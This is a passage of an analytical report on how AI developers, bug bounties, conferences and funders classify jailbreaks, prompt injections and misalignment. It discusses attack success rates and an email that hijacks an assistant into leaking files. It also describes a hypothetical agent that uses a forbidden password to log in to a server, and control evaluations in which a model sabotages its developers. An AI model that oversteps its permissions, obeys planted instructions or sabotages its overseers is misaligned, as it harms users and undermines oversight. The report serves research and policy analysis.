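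Results also depend on what the agent is doing. VentureBeat reported that in February, no attack succeeded against Claude Opus 4.6 in a coding test, even after 200 attempts. When the model operated a computer through its screen, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the chance of at least one success within 200 attempts was 78.6%, or 57.1% with safeguards. By September the pattern had reversed. Anthropic reported that only 0.07% of attempts on Fable 5.1 succeeded in a test of screen control, while the new attacker did well in coding. The models, tests and attackers had all changed, so these figures do not show that coding agents became less secure.

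Anthropic reports that no attacks succeeded against Fable 5.1 as a browser agent in 110 scenarios when it was protected by both probes and a filter that can block dangerous actions. Without these safeguards, 2.64% of attempts succeeded. Opus 5 had a similar result earlier. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reported that result alongside OpenAI's admission the previous December that the problem may never be fully solved. The Fable 5.1 result is encouraging, but the attacks had been developed against an older model, Opus 4.7, and did not adapt to Fable 5.1 or its safeguards. Nasr and colleagues had found the same weakness in earlier tests.

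### Whether jailbreaks and injections come out differently

Jailbreaks and injections look alike inside the model. Nasr and colleagues broke defences against both with the same general methods, and GPT-Red's training covered both. OpenAI's models have also become better at resisting both. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of jailbreaks meant to obtain help with hacking, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI took half the prompts in its fixed tests from an attacking model it had not used to train Astra, to test whether Astra's resistance to jailbreaks extended beyond its training. It also switched off its other safeguards for these tests.

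Resistance to jailbreaks and resistance to prompt injections do not always improve together. Fable 5.1 did better than earlier Claude models on the Gray Swan prompt injection benchmark, but Anthropic found that the same underlying model responded badly to plainly harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models. Those requests were not jailbreaks, so this is only indirect evidence, but it fits Wang and colleagues' finding that refusing harmful requests and ignoring planted instructions are separate skills.

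The bigger difference is in how the surrounding system can prevent the harm. In case B, the user wanted only a summary, so software can block the assistant from sending files and still let it do the task. In case A, the harm is in the chatbot's answer, and no change in permissions would block the nerve-agent recipe but still allow help with chemistry homework. The model, a filter or a person who reviews suspicious accounts has to judge the content.

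The evidence therefore supports the security position more strongly for injections than for jailbreaks. Strict limits can rule out some injections altogether, while training has so far only made them rarer. For jailbreaks of a chatbot, the available defences all depend on fallible judgement, and the model's own training is one of the most important. The difference is smaller when the jailbroken model is an agent, because software can block its use of a tool even after it has complied with a criminal's request.

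Success is also harder to define for a jailbreak. A program can check whether an agent sent a file or made a payment, but deciding whether an answer is dangerous may take an expert. SecurityWeek reported that when a researcher claimed to have jailbroken Claude Fable 5, Anthropic replied that some of the outputs had not come from that model. Anthropic said the rest contained only general, public information and gave no meaningful help to anyone who wanted to cause harm.

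## How AI companies classify attacks in their teams, reports and bug bounties

When someone reports an attack, an AI company has to decide which team should deal with it and whether to pay the person who found it. The large developers publish rules for these decisions as part of their bug bounties, which reward outsiders for reporting flaws privately. The rules show how a company classifies attacks for payment, but they are a poor guide to how seriously it takes a problem. Anthropic, for example, has put a lot of work into stopping jailbreaks but excludes them from its main bounty.

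### The first rules

OpenAI started its first bug bounty in April 2023, inviting people to report "vulnerabilities, bugs, or security flaws" in its systems. Rewards ranged from $200 to $6,500 per flaw, with a maximum of $20,000. According to TechTarget's *OpenAI launches bug bounty program with Bugcrowd*, the rules excluded problems with the content of prompts or responses unless OpenAI could directly verify a further security effect. Anyone who tricked ChatGPT into writing malicious code had to report it through a separate form and received no reward. OpenAI explained that safety issues "are not individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed".

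Google (2023) gave more detail that October. It would accept a prompt injection that the victim could not see and that changed the victim's account, but not a jailbreak "in your own session". An adversarial example qualified if it reliably fooled a security control that an attacker would want to get past, but not if it caused a misclassification with no "compelling attack scenario". Gilmer and colleagues had asked researchers for much the same thing five years earlier.

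Microsoft's *Updating our Vulnerability Severity Classification for AI Systems* (August 2023) introduced a severity scale for AI flaws, and the company opened a bounty for its AI assistant that October. Its *Copilot Bounty Program* now excludes prompt injections with no security impact on anyone except the attacker.

Under these rules, companies mostly accept reports of prompt injections and reject reports of jailbreaks, as Willison's distinction would suggest. But Google and Microsoft classify attacks by who the victim is, while Willison classified them by whether an application had joined trusted text to untrusted text. By Willison's definition, a user who injects instructions into their own chat has carried out a prompt injection, but Microsoft would not pay a bounty for it.

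### Paying for jailbreaks by invitation

In August 2024 Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for new universal jailbreaks, which work on many forbidden questions, in high-risk subjects such as chemical and biological weapons. It had already been paying for reports of some safety flaws in a chatbot's answers, but only from people it invited. Axios' *Anthropic wants to pay hackers to find model flaws* (2024) nevertheless reported that no technology company then had a formal process for paying researchers who found such flaws.

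In *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program*, Anthropic raised the top reward to $25,000 for attacks on a new version of its Constitutional Classifiers, the filters it puts around its models. Few competitors had a similar program. Two months later, the Future of Life Institute's *Bug Bounties for Model Vulnerabilities* (2025) compared seven companies and listed no bounty at DeepSeek, one at Google that excluded jailbreaks, and one at Meta that covered only privacy and security.

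OpenAI began paying for jailbreaks that same month. Its *Agent bio bug bounty* (2025) asked for a universal jailbreak, meaning a single prompt that would get its ChatGPT agent to answer ten dangerous questions about biology and chemistry. *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program* (2025) offered $25,000 to the first person who managed this with GPT-5, and $10,000 to the first team that needed several prompts. In July 2026 OpenAI (2026) made the program permanent and doubled the reward for a universal jailbreak to $50,000. Participants have to apply and sign a non-disclosure agreement.

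OpenAI and Anthropic therefore value some jailbreaks highly, but they want to choose who looks for them, probably because a successful participant gains both a method that others could copy and the dangerous answers it produces.

### OpenAI's separate safety bounty

In March 2026 OpenAI opened a public Safety Bug Bounty for problems that could do real harm "even if they don't meet the criteria for a security vulnerability" (OpenAI, 2026). The safety programme covers prompt injection, in which an attacker's text hijacks someone else's agent and makes it do something harmful or leak private information. Five months earlier, OpenAI's own head of information security had called prompt injection a security problem. OpenAI's safety and security teams sort the reports together and can transfer them "depending on scope and ownership".

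The programme also accepts reports of other harmful actions by OpenAI's agents if the researcher can show plausible and material harm. These reports don't have to involve an attacker, so case C, the agent that logs in to a forbidden server, might qualify. Jailbreaks don't qualify, and OpenAI gives the example of a trick that makes a model use rude language.

A researcher could earn several times as much for the same discovery if OpenAI's safety team passes the report to its security team. SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks* gives the safety programme's maximum reward as $7,500. OpenAI's *Security on the path to AGI* had already announced an increase in the top reward for security flaws from $20,000 to $100,000 in 2025. *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that since November a critical flaw in a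 core product such as ChatGPT can earn up to $30,000 before bonuses, and an exceptional one up to $100,000.

### The chatbot and the email assistant under current rules

Google merged its rewards for AI abuse and AI security into one programme in October 2025. SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program* reports that the programme excludes prompt injections, jailbreaks and alignment issues but covers attacks that change a victim's account or leak sensitive data. These rules are compatible if Google judges an attack by its effect rather than its method. A hidden instruction that made an assistant send out private files would then qualify, but one that made it write a poem would not.

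The rules Anthropic published in May 2026 cover flaws in its "infrastructure and code". They exclude jailbreaks, harmful content and hallucinations, which people can report to a separate email address. They do not name prompt injection. An assistant hijacked this way might count as a flaw in the product's code or as a problem with the model's responses, and Anthropic keeps the right to decide.

| Company | Case A: a user gets a nerve-agent recipe | Case B: a stranger's email makes an assistant send out the user's files |
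|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Outside the public bounties; the private scheme pays only for jailbreaks that defeat its biology challenge | Safety bounty, up to $7,500, if the attack works at least half the time |
| Anthropic | Outside the main bounty; report by email | Not named in the rules |
| Google | Report through the product's feedback button, without a reward | AI bounty, up to $15,000 for leaking sensitive data |
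| Microsoft | Report as "AI derived harm", without a bounty | Copilot bounty, up to $8,000 as manipulation of the model or $12,000 as disclosure of information |

None of the companies offers the public a reward for an ordinary jailbreak like the one in case A. OpenAI, Google and Microsoft would all consider paying for case B, although OpenAI calls it a safety problem and Microsoft calls it a security vulnerability.

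### A severity score, a fix and an owner

Andrew Paverd said on a Microsoft podcast (2024) that any bug bounty first needs a clear definition of a bug, including what it affects and how severe it is. For prompt injection, Microsoft bases severity on what the attacker can reach. It rates a flaw as critical if an attacker can steal another user's data without that user doing anything, and as important, a lower rating, if the user has to click on something first.

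Microsoft has no such severity scale for harmful content. Its list of content problems ranges from weapons information to swearing, and it classifies each report only as in or out of scope for investigation, although it does consider how detailed an answer is and whether the information is already public. Rating a jailbreak requires estimating how much the answer would help a criminal. A company and a researcher can disagree about that, as Anthropic's dispute over the claimed Fable 5 jailbreak showed.

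Companies also want reports that lead to a fix. Google's *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules* contrasted vulnerabilities, which need fixing, with risks of abuse that are often part of how a product works. This favours reports of prompt injection over jailbreaks, because an engineer can often limit what a hijacked assistant can do, while the harm from a jailbroken chatbot is in the answer itself. OpenAI's safety programme allows reports of unlisted flaws if they come with "actionable, discrete remediation steps", which suggests the lack of a fix still counts against jailbreaks.

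The requirement that an injection work at least half the time also makes fixes easier to test. Suppose an attack works 50% of the time and an engineer tries to fix it. If the next five attempts fail, the fix has probably worked, because five failures in a row would happen only about 3% of the time if the fix had done nothing. If the attack works 1% of the time, the engineer needs about 345 failures in a row to be equally confident.

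An email that hijacks 40% of assistants would miss OpenAI's threshold, but it would still be useful to an attacker, who could send it to thousands of people. *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that the threshold is far too high for similar reasons. It also reports that the programme had rewarded only six flaws, with an average payout of $250 over the latest three months. Payouts may be low because researchers have found few important flaws, but low payouts also give them little incentive to look.

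Finally, each report needs a team to handle it. *How we're securing the AI frontier* (Kotsovinos and Flynn, 2025) explains that Google wants people to report harmful answers from inside the product because the feedback tool records the model version and the context. Google's safety teams need those details for "long-term, model-wide safety training", whereas a security team usually wants to reproduce one flaw and fix it.

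A company may also treat a flaw as someone else's responsibility. Microsoft asks people to report vulnerabilities in OpenAI's models directly to OpenAI, so a researcher who finds a flaw in Copilot may first have to work out which company's software caused it. In early 2026, Microsoft ran a short bounty program for its office assistant that excluded flaws in agents that users had designed insecurely. Anthropic makes a similar exception for Claude Code, its programming agent. If a user lets the agent edit files without asking, and another program on the computer then runs one of those files, Anthropic considers the result the user's responsibility.

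### Flaws that are hard to report

Outside researchers complain that this sorting leaves some flaws without a proper reporting channel. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) examined the disclosure policies of 264 companies that build AI products. Of these companies, 36% had no way to report a vulnerability, and only 18% had a policy mentioning AI risks. Companies with AI rules accepted reports of prompt injection (71%) far more often than reports of jailbreaks (27%) or hallucinations (17%).

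Piao and colleagues also compared the policies with 320 publicly recorded incidents involving these companies. The policies mostly covered technical vulnerabilities, but most of the incidents concerned the content of a model's answers. The real mismatch may be smaller, because journalists, users and researchers submit the incidents to the database, and anyone can see an offensive answer while a data leak may go unnoticed. Still, the comparison suggests that companies are least willing to receive reports about the kind of failure people notice most often.

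The four large companies give people somewhere to report almost any problem. Critics mainly object to the terms. A security researcher who reports a flaw that exposes other users' data may receive a reward, while someone who reports a jailbreak to Google uses a feedback button. Critics also object to secrecy. When OpenAI opened its first bounty, Katie Moussouris, head of the security company Luta Security, called its ban on public disclosure "shortsighted" and pointed out that the public might never learn about flaws that OpenAI chose not to fix.

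AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* describes a more open programme at Anthropic for jailbreaks that get hacking help from Claude Fable 5. Anthropic set it up after the American government had reportedly cut off access to the model. The programme pays nothing, but anyone can take part without signing a non-disclosure agreement. Researchers can publish their findings once they have agreed the timing with Anthropic, and can tell other companies about the same jailbreak. AI Frontiers wants Anthropic to extend the programme to jailbreaks involving weapons, and other developers to copy it.

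The freedom to tell other companies matters because one jailbreak often works on several models. *FLARE-AI* (2026), a study of the reporting system, found that even experienced AI researchers struggle to work out where to send a report, and that this problem is especially serious for flaws that many systems share. In 2025, Shayne Longpre and colleagues called for standard flaw reports, legal protection for the researchers who submit them and a way to pass each report to every affected company. Their term "flaw" covers bugs, safety issues and security vulnerabilities, so a researcher would not have to classify a problem before getting help.

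### Chapters in system cards

Companies also have to sort attacks when they write system cards, the reports they publish about new models. Anthropic's May 2025 card for Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 puts jailbreak tests in the results for safeguards, prompt injection under "agentic safety" next to criminal use of agents, and deception and blackmail in an alignment assessment. Three months earlier, the card for Claude 3.7 Sonnet had put prompt injection under computer use, the feature that lets the model operate a computer. Anthropic had therefore begun treating prompt injection as a hazard of agents in general rather than of one feature.

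OpenAI's system card for GPT-5, from August 2025, covers jailbreaks, deception and hallucinations in a chapter on safety challenges, and prompt injections in a separate chapter on red teaming. Both OpenAI and Anthropic therefore put jailbreaks and prompt injections in different chapters, but only Anthropic gave misaligned behaviour its own chapter.

### Google DeepMind's four areas of risk

Google DeepMind explains its categories in more detail in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), which sets out how the company plans to prevent harm severe enough to significantly damage humanity. The paper covers artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined as AI that matches highly skilled adults at a wide range of mental tasks. It groups risks by features such as who has bad intentions, because risks that share these features tend to need similar remedies.

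| Area | What happens | Main cause |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse | A user tells the AI to cause harm, against the developer's intent | The user is an adversary |
| Misalignment | The AI knowingly causes harm, against the developer's intent | The AI is an adversary |
| Mistakes | The AI causes harm without realising it | The world is complex |
| Structural risks | Several people, organisations or AI systems together cause harm that no one of them could have prevented alone | Incentives and culture |

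Misuse and misalignment both go against the developer's wishes, but in misuse the bad intent is the user's, and in misalignment it is the AI's. It is misuse if a hacker asks a model to help attack a power station and it complies, and misalignment if a model gives its supervisors a convincing answer that it knows to be wrong.

Whether a harmful action is misalignment or a mistake depends on what the AI knew. An agent that overloads a power line because it does not know the line needs repair has made a mistake. This distinction resembles Christiano's between motives and competence, but Shah and colleagues use "knowing" very broadly. They count a model as knowing if it has learned an "instinctive" bias, or if training has led it to believe sincerely that a harmful action is good. An AI can also be misaligned without hiding what it is doing, so the agent in case C could be misaligned even if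 it openly reported its forbidden login, provided that it knew about the rule.

Case A is misuse if the user wants to hurt someone. It is less clearly misuse if the user is a student who only wants to see whether the trick works, although the company would defend against both people in the same way. Case B is harder to classify because the person with bad intentions is neither the user nor the AI. It does not fit the table's definition of misuse, which refers to "the user". Elsewhere, Shah and colleagues define misuse as a human deliberately using the system to cause harm, which would include the stranger who sent the email. They acknowledge that the four areas overlap and leave gaps, and give the example of a misaligned AI that recruits a criminal to help it steal its own weights.

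The remedies also overlap. Against misuse, Shah and colleagues propose training models to refuse harmful requests, monitoring users, limiting who can use dangerous abilities and protecting the weights from theft. Against misalignment, they would first train a model without harmful goals. In case that fails, they would treat the model as an "untrusted insider", an idea from computer security, and again rely on monitoring and limits on access. Intent therefore determines what a company tries to change in training but matters much less to the design of the surrounding controls.

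Shah and colleagues leave mistakes and structural risks out of their plan. They think mistakes are much less likely to cause severe harm, because ordinary engineering practices such as testing prevent most disasters from human error. Khlaaf, who accused OpenAI of neglecting basic engineering practices, would presumably be less confident that companies will apply them. Addressing structural risks often requires new laws or institutions, which a developer cannot create alone.

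Four Flynn, DeepMind's head of security, co-wrote the paper and helped announce Google's AI bounty. The jailbreak in case A is among the main dangers the paper is meant to address, but under the bounty's rules, whoever finds it should report it through the feedback button.

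## What conferences and funders counted as safety or as security

Researchers who study attacks also have to classify them to decide where to submit papers and which grants to apply for. Conferences and funders guide these choices with workshop titles, subject lists and eligibility rules. Some institutions have classified the same kind of research as "safety", others as "security", and a few as both.

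### Where papers on attacks appeared

Two of the best-known early papers on adversarial examples appeared in 2014 and 2015 at a machine-learning conference, the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR). Such conferences later added workshops on attacks, usually with "security" in the title. ICML's *Workshop on the Security and Privacy of Machine Learning* (2019) invited specialists in all three fields and warned that people could manipulate and misuse models. AAAI's *Towards Robust, Secure and Efficient Machine Learning* (2021) described adversarial examples as a cause of "serious security concerns" in self-driving cars and face recognition. CVPR's *Adversarial Machine Learning in Real-World Computer Vision Systems and Online Challenges* (2021) also presented attacks as a security problem. The organisers mentioned safety mainly as a reason for the work, since a car that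 an attacker can fool is dangerous.

Other workshops had a wider scope. ICLR's *Towards Trustworthy ML*, in 2020, covered adversarial examples, corrupted training data, fairness, ethics and privacy. Its organisers complained, as Gilmer and colleagues had two years earlier, that much existing research dealt with mathematically convenient problems that were hard to connect to threats against real systems. Also in 2020, a workshop at DSN, a conference on dependable computing, tried to build a single research community around reliability, security, safety and robustness.

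AI safety had no conference of its own in 2021, according to Dean and colleagues, though larger machine-learning conferences had begun to hold regular workshops on it. Much of the discussion of alignment took place on the Alignment Forum and in blog posts, including the one in which Christiano defined alignment narrowly, so a security specialist who read only conference proceedings would have missed that discussion.

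Papers on prompt attacks went to both machine-learning and security conferences. In 2023, Carlini and colleagues presented their attacks on aligned models at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference. That year Greshake and colleagues presented their work on hijacked applications at AISec, a long-running workshop attached to a major security conference. The defences that Nasr and colleagues later broke had also appeared at both kinds of conference. MELON and Data Sentinel both try to detect prompt injections, but MELON appeared at a machine-learning conference and Data Sentinel at a security conference. Circuit Breakers and StruQ both change a model's training, and they too were published at a machine-learning conference and a security conference respectively.

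A conference that combined the two audiences began in 2023. Its name, Secure and Trustworthy Machine Learning (SaTML), mentions neither safety nor alignment.

Subject lists can also combine topics that researchers consider separate. For its 2025 conference, ICLR grouped alignment, fairness, safety, privacy and societal considerations in one subject area, and had no separate area for security. A paper on a new jailbreak and a study of biased loan decisions could therefore have fallen under the same heading. The list was meant for handling thousands of submissions, so it is weak evidence of what anyone thought the fields had in common.

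### The workshop that described two communities

In May 2021 an online ICLR workshop, *Security and Safety in Machine Learning Systems*, addressed the separation between the two fields. Its organisers wrote of making "the first attempts towards bridging the gap of these two communities". In their description, security researchers study worst-case attacks on models and look for defences, while safety researchers look for constraints that an AI system should satisfy, such as that a self-driving car should not hit pedestrians.

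That description of safety is closer to Khlaaf's than to Christiano's, because it starts with a rule about harm and doesn't mention what the system is trying to do. The organisers also allowed for other kinds of safety research, since ICLR's *Call for Papers* (2021) ended its list of topics with "futuristic concerns about AI safety".

Judging by their titles, most of the 50 or so papers on the programme were about security problems (adversarial examples, backdoors and corrupted training data) or defences against them. Only a handful were clearly about safety, including two on keeping a learning system within safe limits and one by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues on moral scenarios for AI agents. The best-paper award went to a method for training models across many devices that was meant to be both fair and robust.

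ICLR (2021) lists the sponsor as Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker that funds much of the research on risks from advanced AI. The sponsorship was only $3,000, but at least three of the nine invited speakers, Aleksander Madry, Zico Kolter and Aditi Raghunathan, have also received Open Philanthropy grants for research on adversarial robustness, as have two of the organisers, Dawn Song and Cihang Xie. Catherine Olsson, who investigated several of those grants for the funder, sat on a panel. Some of the researchers who were supposed to connect safety and security were therefore already using safety funding for work similar to security research.

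Qi and colleagues cite the workshop as evidence that the two communities had developed separately. The workshop is good evidence that its organisers saw a gap, but it isn't independent evidence, because two of them, Song and Bo Li, co-wrote the paper with Qi.

### Counting who works with whom

Co-authorship offers a more systematic test, though the largest published study compares safety with ethics. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, started with 102,329 papers published between 2020 and 2025 at 12 venues for machine learning, language processing, and AI ethics and safety. They searched for 114 safety terms and 102 ethics terms, which left 11,831 papers. Many of these were unrelated, so they used a language model to read the titles and abstracts and discard papers whose main subject was neither safety nor ethics, leaving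 6,442 papers by 20,690 authors.

Roytburg and Miller then scored each paper by dividing the number of safety terms it matched by the total number of terms it matched. A score of 1 meant pure safety and a score of 0 meant pure ethics. They found 2,874 safety papers and 2,959 ethics papers, and only 609 papers (9.5%) were mixed. They scored authors in a similar way and mapped the collaborations among the 4,564 people who had written at least two of the papers.

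Overall, 83.1% of collaborations stayed within one community. The figure for each community is lower, 73.5% for safety researchers and 68.2% for ethics researchers, because a collaboration between the two counts once in the total but lowers both communities' figures. For every 100 collaborations between two safety researchers, there were about 77 between two ethics researchers and 36 between one of each. The overall share is therefore 177 out of 213, or 83%, while the share for safety researchers is 100 out of 136, or about 74%.

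That arithmetic works only if the calculation excludes authors with mixed records, who made up 51% of the people on the map, so the 83.1% covers only collaborations among the less mixed half. Those people did prefer their own community, since random pairing would have kept only about half of their collaborations within it. But most repeat authors had matched terms from both lists, which is hard to reconcile with two completely separate communities.

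Some of the other results are also less dramatic than they first appear. The best-connected 1% of authors lay on 58.0% of the shortest routes between safety and ethics researchers, which Roytburg and Miller take as a sign that contact between the fields depends on a few people. When they shuffled the labels at random, the figure was still 52.9%, so most of the concentration comes from the shape of the network. They also counted how many pairs of authors a chain of five collaborations or fewer could connect:

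| Pair of authors | Connected within five steps |
|---|---|
| Two safety researchers | 23.6% |
| Two ethics researchers | 15.0% |
| One safety and one ethics researcher | 16.9% |

If the labels had been assigned at random, about 21.5% of the safety–ethics pairs would have been connected. The actual share was lower, so the separation is real. But ethics researchers were slightly better connected to safety researchers than to one another.

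### Where these studies put attacks

Nobody seems to have published a comparable count for safety and security, and it would be hard to make one from Roytburg and Miller's data. Their safety terms include jailbreaking and prompt injection, which they list under "Deception & Evasion of Oversight" with sandbagging, in which a model hides its abilities. The list omits adversarial examples, backdoors and data poisoning. They also told the language model that protecting a system from "traditional cybersecurity threats" was not AI safety. Under these rules, a paper on hijacking an email assistant (case B) would probably count as safety, but a paper on altered stop signs could easily be left out.

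Roytburg and Miller included the SaTML conference as one of three venues for ethics and safety, and their filters kept 112 of its 130 papers. They included none of the main security conferences. They describe AI security as a field that adapts the concerns of AI safety to present-day systems, although security specialists were working on attacks on AI systems first.

*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) puts attacks under alignment instead. It divides alignment research into four areas, including robustness and a combined area for red-teaming and safety evaluation. Four of the ten papers in its pilot sample reported worst-case or adversarial results, though one person's reading of ten papers reveals little about the field. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh's 2025 review counted adversarial attacks as a type of safety risk, so the same work can be classified under either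 alignment or safety. A fair comparison of safety with security would first have to remove such papers from both fields and examine separately who wrote them, where they appeared and what threat they assumed.

### Early grants

Funders define a field's boundaries more bluntly than conferences do, because they give no money to proposals outside their scope. In *Funding for alignment research*, Christiano (2017) offered independent researchers about $120,000 to be allocated at his discretion, usually at $10,000 per month of full-time work. The document, headed August 2017, gives October 2017 as the date of the first round of grants, probably a slip for October 2016, since it elsewhere places that round "last October". LessWrong lists a later post by Christiano on the subject from March 2018.

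The money was for reducing the existential risk that AI might have "irreversible unintended effects" on society's future. It did not cover short-term problems or dangers that arise when AI interacts with another technology that is itself an existential threat. A chatbot that helps a terrorist make a biological weapon would seem to fall outside this scope for two reasons, because the harm is intended and the weapon is another technology. But Christiano did not explicitly exclude research on attackers. His 20 suggested topics included whether learning systems could have worst-case guarantees, and an undated list of topics he also circulated has the same wording. An applicant with a defence against adversarial examples could have applied under that topic.

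The US Defense Department's research agency, DARPA, directly funded defences against adversarial attacks. In February 2019 it announced a programme called Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD). DARPA requested proposals for making machine-learning systems much more robust to these attacks. Most existing defences blocked particular attacks and failed against others, so the agency wanted defences that would work against broad categories of attack. Researchers were to start with images, then move on to video, audio and systems that combine several sensors.

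DARPA's GARD programme was about attackers, but the agency also used the language of safety. Its *Defending Against Adversarial Artificial Intelligence* (2019) uses the example of an altered stop sign and calls the general problem an "acute safety challenge". Hava Siegelmann, the programme's manager, said machine learning had to be "safe and incapable of being deceived".

DARPA was stricter about how to test the defences. On its *GARD* page, it warns that researchers often measure robustness in simple ways that may have no relevance to security, and promises tests based on realistic scenarios. Gilmer and colleagues had asked for roughly such tests the year before. GARD's researchers built a shared platform for these tests and a set of images of physical patches that can fool object detectors. UMIACS's *DARPA Awards $3.1M for ML Researchers to Counter Rising Threat of Attacks* describes one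 award, to a University of Maryland team that named copyright filters and terrorist-detection systems among its likely targets. Tom Goldstein, a member of the team, later helped organise the 2021 ICLR workshop. DefenseScoop (2024) reported in March that DARPA had handed GARD's defences to the Pentagon's main AI office.

### Robustness research as AI safety

Open Philanthropy funded much the same kind of research as DARPA, but for a different stated reason. An early grant with "security" in its title gave $100,000 to support "machine learning security" research by Dan Boneh and Florian Tramèr at Stanford. Open Philanthropy explained that such research probes the worst-case performance of models, which it considered a promising way to make sure they were "doing the right thing" in general. Safety researchers had made the same argument for adversarial testing.

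Most of Open Philanthropy's later grants, made between about 2020 and 2022, were instead labelled "adversarial robustness as a means to improve AI safety". The largest, $1.43 million over three years, went to Madry at MIT. Others included $730,000 for Ludwig Schmidt at the University of Washington, $330,000 each for Song at Berkeley and Kolter at Carnegie Mellon, and $330,792 for Dimitris Tsipras at Stanford. Smaller grants went to Xie at Santa Cruz ($265,000) and Raghunathan at Berkeley ($87,829). The Longterm Wiki entry *University of Southern California — Adversarial Robustness Research* records $320,000 for Robin Jia in August 2021, and another entry in the same online database records $330,792 for Shibani Santurkar at Stanford that month.

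A further $343,235 for Raghunathan after the move to Carnegie Mellon brought the ten grants to about $4.5 million. The funder described this last grant only as research on adversarial examples, dropping the earlier phrase about improving AI safety, but still listed it under "potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence", like the others.

The same heading also covered security research. Open Philanthropy gave $150,000 to the Berryville Institute of Machine Learning to catalogue known attacks on machine-learning systems and analyse the risks in their design. Its AI-risk team hoped the work would "advance the field of machine learning security". The team evidently thought that a project could reduce risks from advanced AI and still be security research.

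The grants show that a leading safety funder accepted the argument for studying attacks, though it may not have expected real attackers to cause the harm it feared. A funder who sees attacks as a way to expose a model's hidden faults can support the same experiment as one who worries about criminals, and the two may disagree only when they decide which faults matter.

### The programme that excluded adversaries

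In February 2023 the US National Science Foundation (NSF), the government's main funder of basic research outside medicine, opened a much narrower programme, *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023). NSF planned to spend $20 million over two years on making systems that use machine learning safe "with high levels of confidence". The programme description stated that "research on securing learning-enabled systems against adversaries is not in scope".

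NSF ran the programme with Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures, the foundation that supplied most of Open Philanthropy's money. Open Philanthropy contributed $5 million, a quarter of the planned total. It had funded work on adversarial robustness as a way to improve AI safety, but this safety programme excluded work on adversaries.

The rest of the scope was close to what safety researchers had asked for. Applicants could study rare events, unfamiliar conditions and human error. They had to define "safe" precisely for their system and produce evidence that the system met that definition. The programme covered "unknown unknowns" and models that competently pursue unintended objectives, which describes the agent in case C quite well. It also excluded projects that would improve safety mainly by making a system better at its ordinary task. Ren and colleagues applied a similar test the following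 year, and resistance to jailbreaks did well on it, but the programme's rule about adversaries excluded such research.

The exclusion was probably administrative, because NSF could already fund such research elsewhere. Its 2023 budget listed adversarial machine learning among the attacks that its cybersecurity research should address. *Secure and Trustworthy Cyberspace (SaTC)*, the call for its separate cybersecurity programme, later added the security of generative AI to its topics. A researcher with a defence against prompt injection could apply there. It was harder to place a project that needed both safety and security work, such as a method to protect an agent from planted instructions and from its own misreadings.

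One week after NSF opened its safety programme, Germany's agency for cybersecurity innovation published a call for research on AI security. Cyberagentur (2023) described the five-year programme, "Robust and Secure Machine Learning", as its largest on the security of AI so far. The programme aimed to make AI more reliable and harder to manipulate. Its title included "robust", which NSF had listed as a safety property.

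### Open Philanthropy's 2025 preferences

By 2025 Open Philanthropy had become more explicit about which attacks interested it. Its *Request for Proposals* (2025) announced about $40 million for technical AI safety research and listed 21 research areas in five groups. The first group, "Adversarial machine learning", included jailbreaks, backdoors and alternatives to adversarial training, all among the funder's favourite topics.

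In the detailed guide to its *TAIS RFP* (2025), Open Philanthropy explained that jailbreaks were useful because they showed how well current techniques instil rules in a model. It cared more about inputs that trigger bad behaviour by accident than about inputs that ask for something harmful, and described this as being "more interested in safety" than security. One suggested project was to search records of real use for misbehaviour, after removing every input designed as an attack.

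The funder also wanted "competent violations", in which an agent effectively pursues a forbidden goal, rather than cases where a model is confused or makes things up. It expected mistakes to become rarer as models improved. Christiano had separated motives from competence on similar grounds in 2018, but the guide applies the distinction to behaviour that researchers can observe. When an agent takes many steps, researchers can check whether its actions keep serving the same goal when the situation changes.

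Under these preferences, the agent in case C, which uses a forbidden password without any attacker's encouragement, looks close to ideal. However, the funder preferred to study rules trained into the model over rules a user states in the prompt, and a company would probably have told its agent about the forbidden server in the prompt. For the same reason, the funder was less interested in prompt injection (case B). The jailbroken chatbot in case A was eligible, since a developer had clearly tried to prevent the answer, but a proposal to study an agent carrying out a harmful plan would have been stronger than one to study a chatbot that gives one bad answer.

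Two other parts of the guide differ on whether to fix the model or the system around it. For alternatives to adversarial training, the funder accepted only methods that improve a single model. It reasoned that monitors have faults too, and that people or the model itself might learn to evade them. For "control evaluations", it wanted work on the system around the model. In these tests, one team plays a model that is trying to sabotage its developers, and another team tries to get useful work from the model while catching the sabotage. The funder acknowledged that much of this overlaps with security research on prompt injection. The main difference is that a saboteur has to succeed before anyone catches it, which makes the defenders' job much easier than blocking every injection.

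The call also included "robust unlearning", a topic with a clear human attacker. Robust unlearning means removing information from a model, such as virology knowledge that could help someone make a biological weapon, so thoroughly that a person with full access to the weights cannot recover it. Open Philanthropy (since renamed Coefficient Giving) listed the topic among its research areas but not among its favourites.

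The UK AI Security Institute, formerly the AI Safety Institute, opened a fund called the Alignment Project in July 2025, initially worth £15 million. In the same year, DARPA began a programme that tests battlefield AI by attacking it. DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025) told applicants that the attackers could target a system's software and communications as well as its model, provided that the purpose was to affect the AI.

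### Which programmes accepted work on attackers

| Programme | Heading | Did it accept work on attackers? |
|---|---|---|
| Christiano, 2017 | Alignment | Not excluded by name, but the harm had to be unintended |
| DARPA, GARD, 2019 | Defence against deception | Yes, this was its purpose |
| Open Philanthropy, robustness grants, about 2020–2022 | Risks from advanced AI | Yes, as a way to improve safety |
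| NSF, Safe Learning-Enabled Systems, 2023 | Safety | No |
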